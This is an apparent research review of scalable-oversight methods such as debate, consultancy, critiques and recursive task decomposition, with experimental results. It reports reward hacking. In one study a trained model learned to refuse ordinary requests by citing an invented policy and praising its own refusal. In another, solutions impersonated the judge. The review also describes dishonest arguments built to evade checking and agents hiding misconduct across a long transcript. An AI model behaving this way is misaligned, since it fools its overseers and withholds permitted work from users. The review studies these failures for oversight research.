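Debate theory predicts that a judge who hears both sides can settle questions it could not settle with help from one side alone. The training results are also consistent with a more modest explanation, that the critic only keeps the proposer from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. An experiment with images helps distinguish between these explanations.

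It reworks an experiment from *AI safety via debate*. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only 4 of the 36 squares of a picture. In consultancy, one agent names what the picture shows and chooses all 4 squares. In debate, an opponent chooses two of them. The agents are search programs that look for the best squares to reveal, so there are no written arguments.

The first set of tests used a frozen judge trained on random squares. As the consultant got better at choosing squares that swayed this judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. When the consultant faced an opponent, accuracy changed little. But a much simpler method, averaging the frozen judge's outputs over random sets of squares without any debaters, came within three points of the best debate result on every set of images.

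In the second set of tests, the judge kept learning while the agents played against it. Each protocol had the same budget of at most 1,296 sets of squares tried per picture. On handwritten digits, when the judge was told which answer the agent had chosen, consultancy reached 94.4% and two-turn debate 94.1%. No form of debate meaningfully beat consultancy once the judge could adapt.

These results fit the more modest explanation, and they suggest that retraining the judge could compete with debate. But pictures suit averaging, because four random squares usually give some information about the whole picture. Four random lines of the billing program would almost never include the cancellation date. The judge was also too small to follow an argument, so the experiment tests only the choice of evidence, not the explanations a language model could give.

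In theory, too, a simpler method could train a model better than debate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that most earlier analysis covered the game between the debaters and ignored what the model learns from it. They prove that in some cases adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge. They also prove that a judge's wrong verdicts, even if rare, can cause a large error in what the model learns.

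### A first attempt at prover-estimator training

Prover-estimator debate is meant to stop a dishonest player from hiding a flaw among many subclaims. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models to play it. They used questions about long stories, mostly with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in each role. They trained the estimator to assign accurate probabilities to the prover's subclaims, and rewarded the prover for finding subclaims where those probabilities were wrong. A larger model checked the final subclaims.

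Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50%, even though it could read the story. The prover barely changed from the model it started from. Its subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, so settling a subclaim often gave no information about the original answer. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar trouble, and the larger one took four days for 120 rounds of training.

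Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because an incentive that favours honesty in theory may give a learning algorithm no signal it can learn from. They may be right, but their experiment can't rule out simpler causes, because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the checking was noisy. They also say that the results do not refute the protocol. In further work, they plan to first make the checking more reliable, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only later train both players together.

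### Baselines that debate has yet to face

The DeepMind experiment compared debate with one simple alternative and tested two modifications of it. A developer with the same budget could choose other alternatives.

**Early stopping.** Knowing when to stop requires some known answers, but far fewer than training does. With 500 labelled problems and an accuracy near 73%, the estimate would be off by up to about four points, which is too coarse to find the exact peak but good enough to notice a collapse. Even without labels, a developer could have noticed that 90% of the solutions contained text impersonating the judge, or that the judge's reasoning had shrunk by more than 80%. A simple filter that removed such text before the judge saw it would take even less work, although the model might then learn another way to fool the judge.

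A panel of unrelated judge models would be harder to fool than one judge voting eight times if a trick works on only one of the models. The panel would help less against tricks that work on most language models.

**A stronger judge that reasons for longer** is the alternative with the most evidence. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used those judges to train models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on open-ended requests. The study treated the larger model's scores as ground truth.

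Judges that gave a score without reasoning failed every time, with the trained models earning close to the maximum reward while the larger model's scores fell. Bigger judges only delayed this failure. Neither a penalty for drifting too far from the original model nor a detailed marking guide for each request prevented it.

Using judges that reasoned first did not solve the problem. The larger model also gave high scores to the models they trained, but when the team read the outputs of the most successful one, they found it had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, and add a note praising the refusal. Asked for an essay on good habits, it answered that platform policy did not allow essays. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter model beat the comparison model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time on creative writing. The trick still worked after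 the team rewrote the larger model's instructions to target it.

So a reasoning judge is harder to hack, but a model that succeeds may fool stronger judges as well. This makes a better judge's score weak evidence that training has worked, and the same applies to debate on any task without known answers. The study also shows that testing a judge on fixed answers is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the larger model slightly more often than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning, but training against it led to much worse results, as scored by the larger model.

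Models trained with judges that reasoned for about 1,000 tokens per verdict scored better than models trained with judges that used 200 or 40. But Liu and colleagues needed as much hardware to run the reasoning judge as to train the model, so this alternative can take as much compute as adding a critic. DeepMind's normal judge already reasoned before voting, and the model trained with RLAIF still hacked it. It is still unknown whether a larger judge, given the compute that debate spends on critiques, would have resisted hacking as well as the small judge did with a critic's help.

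**Training the critic as the judge.** A developer who has known answers for a sample of problems could train the stronger model to grade solutions and drop the weak judge. Kenton and colleagues tried this as a side experiment, and the model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict, it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. The model could therefore recognise many errors that it could not convince the judge of, and that knowledge goes unused when a weaker judge makes the final decision.

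## Helping human judges with debate and critiques

Experiments with model judges are a poor guide to whether debate helps people. The tricks that fooled DeepMind's judge model may fool people too, but a person can also run the code, look things up or take a day to decide. A developer who pays people to label answers needs to know whether they label better with a protocol than alone, and whether they label better than they would by accepting the model's answer. Most experiments with human judges test the first comparison only in part, and few test the second.

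### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In the first human experiments, debate did not help judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested single-turn debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) and two-turn debate in a second paper that year. Carro and colleagues describe the debates as short and say the judges lacked full access to the text.

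*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with skilled human debaters. Michael (2024) said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the team hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge could not read, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after hearing one consultant argue for an assigned answer, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy better.

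The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with no debate, while Michael and colleagues compared it with a consultant who is wrong half the time. The judges could not read the story, so we can't tell from the experiment how debate would help a reviewer who can read all 4,000 lines of the billing program.

Judges also made different mistakes in debate and consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Similarly, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that with AI consultants, the most common error by far was the judge's failure to extract the key evidence. In its debates, most wrong verdicts followed a poor performance by the debater with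 the correct answer, who usually chose weak quotations. Inattention was also more than twice as common among the causes of debate errors as among those of consultancy errors. Judges found debates hard to follow more often than consultancies, and a tired code reviewer would probably be prone to both this and inattention.

Michael and colleagues recommend giving judges calibration training and continuous feedback, and testing them on questions that exploit common biases. In the talk, Michael added that debate may need many people and the kind of investment developers already put into RLHF before it can compete. That makes sense if good judging is a skill, but the experiments with volunteers and crowdworkers don't account for the training it would require.

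### Judges who start out wrong

Judges usually already have beliefs about the claims they assess. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from a consultant who had a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy was ten points higher after debate than after consultancy, but debate improved on the judges' initial answers by 6.9 points. The rest of the gap came from debate's slightly higher starting accuracy and the decline under consultancy.

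Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of human experiments in 2026, with 507 judgments. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for an assigned statement and the judge could ask questions. Each participant chose a statement, heard the debate or the consultant, and chose again.

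The study sorted people by whether they began with a true or false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to get questions about their history wrong. The number of people who changed their answer can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Protocol and starting belief | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
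|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 | 7 |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy brought no improvement but raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

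These figures are encouraging for debate as a way to correct false beliefs, but they are weaker evidence about labelling. The study had no separate group that answered twice without help, so we don't know how much of the gain came from debate and how much from people simply thinking again. Luck may also have contributed. The debate group began at 41% on questions with two options. If that score were only bad luck, guessing again would raise it to 50% on average, which is more than half of the observed gain. Luck can't explain all of it, because the people with false beliefs had a reason to be wrong the first time.

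The 92 judges' final accuracy was 57.6%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than a coin flip even after the debate. Their nine-point lead over the consultancy group at the end could also be due to chance. Debate's advantage is clearer in how much each group's accuracy changed, which differed by about 19 points, but the debate group also had more room to improve. The study matched the two formats on number of rounds but not on time.

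The gain from debate also depends on how many judges start with a false belief. Carro and colleagues wanted about half to do so, and when the volunteers did not divide evenly, a script removed some of the larger group at random. This is a sensible way to test whether debate corrects mistakes or causes them, but a company would hire reviewers who know the subject. If nine in ten judges began with a true belief, and each group responded to debate as in the table, accuracy would rise from 57.5% to 67.6%. That is a gain of 10 points instead of 16, and most of it would depend on the six people who changed to the right answer and the two who changed to the wrong one. On a topic that most reviewers misunderstand, the gain could be larger than 16 points.

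Asking a model would have been more accurate for these questions. The models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges were right about 80% of the time on average before seeing any debate, when the team had not instructed them to hold a particular belief. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time. Debate helped models less than it helped people, perhaps because the models already knew most of what they could learn from it. A developer might still want a human verdict because the model might lie, but would get many more wrong labels.

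### Several judges and confident judges

Combining votes produced the highest human accuracy in the study. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from existing participants who had seen the same debate, then counted their votes. Majority voting was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65.3% accuracy, compared with 45.8% before the debate. Confidence weighting got only two more groups right than majority voting.

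Much of that rise came from the debate itself. In the three conditions that supplied the votes, individual judges were right between 54% and 63% of the time after a debate. Voting therefore added a few points but took three times the labour. Letting people discuss the question in a chat room did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after.

Confidence may be more useful for deciding which labels to keep. People who had seen a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85. Only 27.6% of the judgments met that threshold. A developer could keep only those, but the training data would then contain mostly questions that people found easy, which need a protocol least.

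None of these experiments tests the obfuscated arguments that worry theorists, which look much like honest arguments to a judge. *Debate update*, the post on the experiments that first exposed the problem, points out that any single step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. A debate about supersonic aircraft with three turns of 100 words leaves little room for such a dishonest argument to develop. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, thinks later oversight experiments have been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem, and wants more studies with human participants.

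### Doing better than the model alone

A 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that people could do better than simply accepting a model's answers, without any elaborate protocol. Participants talked to an imperfect language model before answering hard multiple-choice questions, and did better than either people or the model working alone. Some questions tested factual knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) and others understanding of long texts (QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

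Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation, that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6), and the gap was wider in a replication (3.6 compared with 5.8).

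A person who answers the questions they know and defers to a model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, even if nobody detects any errors. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers and guesses the others from four options, which gives an expected score of 47.5%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers instead of guessing, they score 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%. But if a better model knows everything the person knows, the combination no longer beats the model alone.

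The message counts don't prove that people did this. Harder questions would lead to longer conversations and more errors under almost any strategy, and the reading questions showed no such pattern. But the alternative explanation is plausible enough that when a human–model team outperforms both the person and the model working alone, the result no longer counts as evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes.

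Recchia and colleagues then tried to remove the person's private knowledge. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants knew that the model, GPT-3.5, was right most of the time. The researchers chose questions so that its direct answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants also saw the model's arguments for both options, which resembles a one-round debate.

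People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer the model gave. They scored 73% with the two arguments and 69% without them. This difference was not reliable overall, although in an exploratory analysis the arguments did make people more accurate when the model was wrong. The 55% figure for unaided people came from each participant's first guess, and the main task took about seven minutes per question.

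The counts show why. The model was wrong once for each participant, or 192 times. Participants rescued 72 of those answers, but the overall score implies that they also rejected about 100 of the 576 right ones. In general, let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, c the share of its wrong answers that the person catches, and d the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Checking is more accurate than deference only if

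(1 − a) × c > a × d, or equivalently c/d > a/(1 − a).

The participants caught about 38% of wrong answers and rejected about 18% of right ones, a ratio of 2.1, when they needed more than 3. The requirement gets harder to meet as the model improves:

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Ratio c/d needed to match deference | Wrong answers a person must catch if they reject 5% of right ones |
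|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | Not possible |

This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. If approving a faulty billing program costs five times as much as sending back a sound one, the required ratio for a model that is right 95% of the time falls from 19 to 3.8. So a reviewer can be worth paying for even if they lower the share of correct verdicts. Readers can't tell whether this is the case from a study that reports only accuracy or leaves out the model's own score.

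The successful conversations may not be a good guide to the future either. In 20 of the 72 rescued cases, the model had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand but gave the participant the right answer. In another 40, the participant caught it contradicting itself or pieced the right answer together from several replies. Models in 2026 contradict themselves less than GPT-3.5 did, and a model that set out to deceive would try to stay consistent.

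This pattern extends beyond language models. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams usually beat both when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI system when the system was better, as it is in the tasks that concern oversight. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and those from the last two years showed no overall gain or loss.

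### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues ran a second experiment with better conditions, since seven minutes with a chatbot is not much time. They recruited 106 freelancers they had already tested on a smaller version of the task. Each freelancer answered 48 questions from similar subjects. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research took roughly 1,700 hours in total. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

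The two groups had the same target for research time, so this is one of the few human experiments to roughly match the time spent. The results were nearly identical:

| What participants had | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web search | 53 on average per group | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, web search and its research questions | 53 on average per group | 73% |
| Web search only | 10 | 73% |
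| (GPT-4's answer accepted without checking) | None | 75% |

The comparison with people who had no AI help is only suggestive, because they were an extra group of only ten and were not randomly assigned. Their scores also varied much more than those of the 106 people who saw the model's answer. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than anyone who saw the answer, and two scored below 60%. The scores of people who saw the answer stayed close to the model's 75%, as we would expect if many of them ended up agreeing with it. A company might gain more by finding reviewers like the top two than by giving an average reviewer a protocol.

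As participants did their research, they became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who confirms one claim in an explanation may trust the conclusion more, even if the mistake is elsewhere. In the billing program, a reviewer could confirm that the tax rates and rounding are correct and become more confident that the program works, without checking how it handles 29 February.

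The usual remedies did not prevent this. Participants recorded their own guess before they saw the model's answer. The later recruits could also earn $15 for each correct answer, yet their confidence in wrong answers rose as well. Hiding the model's answer might help, but reviewers can often guess what a capable model would say, which Recchia and colleagues call an implicit consultancy effect. For example, a person asked whether a model is well behaved already knows which answer the model would give.

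In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stress that their results concern simple protocols and are not strong evidence about scalable oversight as a whole. Neither experiment used a full debate with rebuttals. But in 2025 they knew of no published test in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The experiments by Carro and colleagues don't provide such a test, because their consultant argued for an assigned answer.

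### Critiques for human reviewers

A single written critique takes less work than a debate and fits easily into a reviewer's routine. Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied critiques of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of model-written code. Summarizing this work, Elasky and colleagues report that critiques helped people find flaws, but that the critics also invented some.

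A critic can help a reviewer find more flaws and still make the reviewer's labels less accurate. Suppose a reviewer has 200 programs, of which 10 are faulty. Alone, the reviewer catches 4 of the faulty programs and wrongly rejects 5 sound ones, so 189 verdicts are correct (94.5%). With a critic, the reviewer catches 7 but believes enough invented complaints to reject 19 sound programs, so only 178 verdicts are correct (89%). Whether the extra bugs caught justify the lower accuracy depends on how much harm a missed bug would do.

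Critiques also take up the reviewer's time. Ten minutes spent dismissing a false complaint about a date can't go into reading the rest of the program. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how this can happen. It gave some participants research questions that worked like a mild critique, pointing them to where to look without identifying what was wrong. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the questions did slightly worse than those without them, 72% against 74%. That difference disappeared among later recruits, who were offered a bonus for correct answers and could stop early or continue past 20 minutes.

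A fair trial for the billing company would give two groups of reviewers the same total time, with one group spending part of it on the critique, and would record the critic's own verdict on every program. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 70% in the share of faults caught, the trial would need about 350 faulty programs per group. Most of the human experiments described here could have missed a difference of that size.

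The reviewers must also know enough to use the help. *nyu code debates update postmortem* describes an attempt to test debate with judges who had no programming experience. The judges had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce. They heard either language models debate the question or a single model argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The team ran two pilots and then dropped the project in that form. So there is still no good evidence on whether debate could let someone who can't read code review the billing program.

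More computation doesn't necessarily make AI feedback more useful to an expert, either. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) covered 44 meta-analyses in economics. The researchers who wrote each one ranked three AI reports on it without knowing which system had produced which report. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model, and the other two came from tools in which several models debated the paper. Havranek and Irsova had built these tools and expected them to win. All the reports had the same length and layout.

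The economists preferred the single pass to both tools, by 0.66 and 0.57 places in a ranking of three, although one of the tools had used about thirty times as many tokens. They ranked the reports by how useful they found them, so the study doesn't show which report found the most real errors, and an author may dislike the most accurate criticism. The result still matters to anyone choosing a critic for human reviewers, because AI judges were a poor substitute for asking the economists themselves. Gemini, the only AI judge whose model family had written none of the reports, would have given first place to the tool that used about thirty times as many tokens.

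## Splitting a task into parts that can be checked

A critique tells a reviewer where to look in a long piece of work. Recursive decomposition cuts the work into pieces short enough to check in full:

1. Split the task into parts, and split again any part that is still too large to check.
2. Have a model solve each of the smallest parts.
3. Check each solution.
4. Combine the solutions into an answer to the task one level up.
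5. Check the combination, then repeat steps 4 and 5 until the whole task has an answer.

The billing program's 4,000 lines might split into ten modules of ten functions each. Each function would then be about 40 lines, which the reviewer can read carefully. In step 5, the reviewer reads the descriptions of a module's ten functions and checks whether together they do what the module should do. The reviewer doesn't have to reread the code, but this only works if the descriptions mention everything that matters.

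In recursive reward modelling, developers train assistants to help with these checks. They first train a model on people's judgements of the smallest parts. That model then helps people judge answers one level up, for example by describing what each function does, and developers use those judgements to train the model for the next level. People still make the judgements, but at the higher levels they rely mostly on their assistants to understand the work.

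### What splitting costs and how errors add up

If each split makes b parts and there are d levels of splitting, a checker has to check bᵈ smallest parts and (bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1) combinations. Ten parts per split and two levels give 100 smallest parts and 11 combinations, or 111 checks. Splitting in two each time gives almost as many combinations as smallest parts, so wider splits need fewer checks for the same number of smallest parts, although each combination is harder to check.

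Judging the whole program therefore takes at least as much reading as going through the code once. Splitting the task saves reading during training, when developers can get a label on one function from someone who has read none of the others.

The chance of at least one error grows quickly with the number of checks. If 100 independent checks are each 99% reliable, they are all right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To raise that to 99%, each check would have to be about 99.99% reliable.

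How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose one of 100 functions is faulty, and the reviewer misses 1% of faulty functions and rejects 1% of sound ones. The fault gets through 1% of the time, but there is a 63% chance that the reviewer rejects at least one of the 99 sound functions. Checking the rejected functions again corrects most of these false alarms and takes little work, since there are about two rejections on average.

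Having three people check every function and taking the majority verdict cuts the error rate per function from 1% to about 0.03%. All 100 verdicts are then right about 97% of the time, but this takes three times as much checking. If half of each checker's errors come from a misunderstanding that all three share, the chance that all 100 verdicts are right can't exceed about 61%.

Spot checks take less work and do well when faults are common. Checking 20 of the 100 functions finds at least one of five faulty ones about 68% of the time, but if only one is faulty, it finds it only 20% of the time. That may be enough in training, where the model makes thousands of attempts and spot checks will eventually catch a mistake it keeps repeating, but it isn't enough to approve one billing program.

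Checking each part separately, even repeatedly, doesn't reveal faults in how the parts work together. Suppose one function moves a 29 February cancellation to 1 March and issues a final bill then, while another charges every account still open at the end of February. Each does what its description says, but together they charge the customer twice. To find the fault, a reviewer would have to consider the two functions together, and 100 functions form 4,950 such pairs.

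### Summarising whole books

OpenAI ran the main test of decomposition with human labellers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13. Two more rounds of merging usually produced a summary of the whole book. The model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, as context for the story so far.

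Labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. This is a simple form of recursive reward modelling, in which the lower-level summaries assist the labellers.

A labeller took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. In the time needed for 100,000 small labels, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 books. These figures don't measure how much labelling time each method needs to reach a given quality. A label on one passage carries much less information about what makes a good book summary than a label on the whole book does. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on whole-book labels for comparison, because they thought it would probably be infeasible.

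To test the summaries, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020. They gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and over 15% a score of 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Scores for whole books were lower than scores for any of the smaller tasks because errors accumulated from one level to the next. A model trained only on the opening passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level.

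Splitting the task caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which had only the local context, reported a marriage proposal. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. Wu and colleagues also worried about losing details that are too minor for any chapter summary but together form a major theme. They would have liked labellers to consult the original text when summaries were confusing, but chose a simpler design, partly because of the models' short context.

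Longer context windows have removed one of the two reasons for splitting books. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens. GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts a million, so a model can now read most novels in one pass. A person still needs 12 hours to read one, but a developer can have a single model grader check a summary against the whole book, a baseline that did not exist in 2021. For books that exceed the window, *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still merges summaries of chunks. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) adds source passages back at each merge, which is close to the fix Wu and colleagues had in mind.

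### Splitting compared with a single prompt

A text that fits in the context window may still be too long for a model to use well. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) at the research organisation Ought tested this with an earlier GPT-3 model in *Iterated Decomposition*. They asked the model whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was.

| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 trials) | What was it? (20 trials) |
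|---|---|---|
| Whole paper in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Keyword rule, with no language model | 94% | 10% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |

On the first question, nearly all of the improvement came from asking about each paragraph separately and combining the answers. But a rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" did almost as well. The evidence for decomposition is stronger on the second question, although the difference is only 13 correct answers against 6. Decomposition also had a larger budget, with many model calls against one for the direct prompt, and the team had refined it over several rounds by studying its failures.

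Combining the answers can be hard too. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Press and others in which, when a model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. The result dates from 2022, but it shows why step 5 needs its own check.

A newer method lets the model choose how to split the task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed keeping the long text in a programming environment outside the model's context. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up and send slices to other model calls. In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

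| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 directly | Code but no further calls | Code and one level of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

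The baseline was a direct call to GPT-5. It cost the same as decomposition only on the first task, where some inputs did not fit in GPT-5's context window. Most of the gain on that task came from keeping the text outside the context, and splitting the work among further calls added little. On the counting task, decomposition cost three times as much as a direct call, so a vote among three direct answers would have been a fairer baseline. On the pairs task, direct calls failed so completely that a vote would hardly have helped.

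Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the input and found that the recursive method consistently beat GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens. A 4,000-line program probably exceeds that, with about 40,000 tokens, but their tasks involved finding and sorting information, so the results may not predict how well the method finds bugs.

Adding more levels of calls sometimes lowered scores. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 66.0 on repository questions with no further calls but 44.0 with three levels. It often made syntax errors in its code, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. GPT-5's score on the pairs task, however, rose to 76.0 with three levels.

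Finding a good split can be the hardest part. On a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its maths score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding hints on how to split the problems raised the scores to 65.6% overall and 32.0% in maths. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive split that greatly reduces the context needed, but a model still has to find that split.

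An obvious use in oversight is to check the transcript of an AI agent that has worked for days, but none of these experiments tested that. In them, the model had a specific question to answer, whereas a reviewer looking for misconduct may not know what to search for. The agent might also copy a password early on and use it hours later, with neither step looking suspicious on its own.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

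Splitting a task for oversight also assumes that people who each see one part can together reach the right verdict. Ought (2020) tested this with 49 claims about film reviews. An expert who had read the review supported each claim, whether true or false, with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judgement covered a single step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

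The method was right 69% of the time, compared with 55% when judges saw only the claim. It approved one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. However, Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and accuracy was as low as 55% under other rules.

Under one of these other rules, the method approved nine false claims. In eight of them, judges had overlooked missing evidence. For instance, one set of subclaims showed that a film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but not that the reviewer was glad its political message had spread. The experiment did not compare the method with judges who read the whole review, which was about a page long. For a text of that length, reading it all is probably better.

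Recursive self-critique narrows the judge's task without dividing the work into parts. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had one person write a critique comparing two answers to a question, and another person compare two such critiques. Each person also gave their own answer. A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so the team compared it with majority votes that took about the same total effort. The study had 32 participants and 64 questions per task.

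| Task | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Maths | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The extra level beat the better of the two votes by at most four points, and one question is worth 1.6 points. These results are consistent with a small benefit or none.

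Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers and critiques written by AI models that were better at the tasks than the people were. People were more accurate than the model's previous output in 10 of 12 comparisons. But the team had removed questions the model always got wrong and questions it always got right, and on the latter a person could only have lowered the score. The team also compared people with the model's average accuracy rather than with a vote among its answers.

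Models gained little from critiquing themselves. When Qwen2.5-14B saw one right answer and one wrong one, its critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time, and two further levels of critique did not improve this. When both answers were wrong, it almost never reached the right one. Newer models may do better, but extra levels help only if the critic can tell which side is right.

### Checking one fact instead of all of them

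The methods described so far try to check every part. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to choose what to check. One model writes a short biography, and the critic picks out a claim that is likely to be wrong. An automatic validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0, and if it is right, the rewards are reversed. Because the validator decides the rewards, rather than a judge as in proposer-critic debate, the critic gains nothing from a persuasive false accusation.

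The baseline, FactTune-FS, checked every fact during training. The table shows the share of correct facts in biographies of 50 new people and the total number of checks used in training.

| Writer and length | Every fact checked | Critic chooses | Reduction in checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 sentences | 0.754 (214,911 checks) | 0.776 (57,600) | 3.7 times |
| Qwen3-4B, 8 sentences | 0.775 (341,657) | 0.817 (48,000) | 7.1 times |
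| Qwen3-8B, 4 sentences | 0.786 (168,735) | 0.796 (38,400) | 4.4 times |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 sentences | 0.867 (438,949) | 0.889 (76,800) | 5.7 times |

The saving is larger for longer biographies because they contain more facts to check, but the critic always names four per biography. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts.

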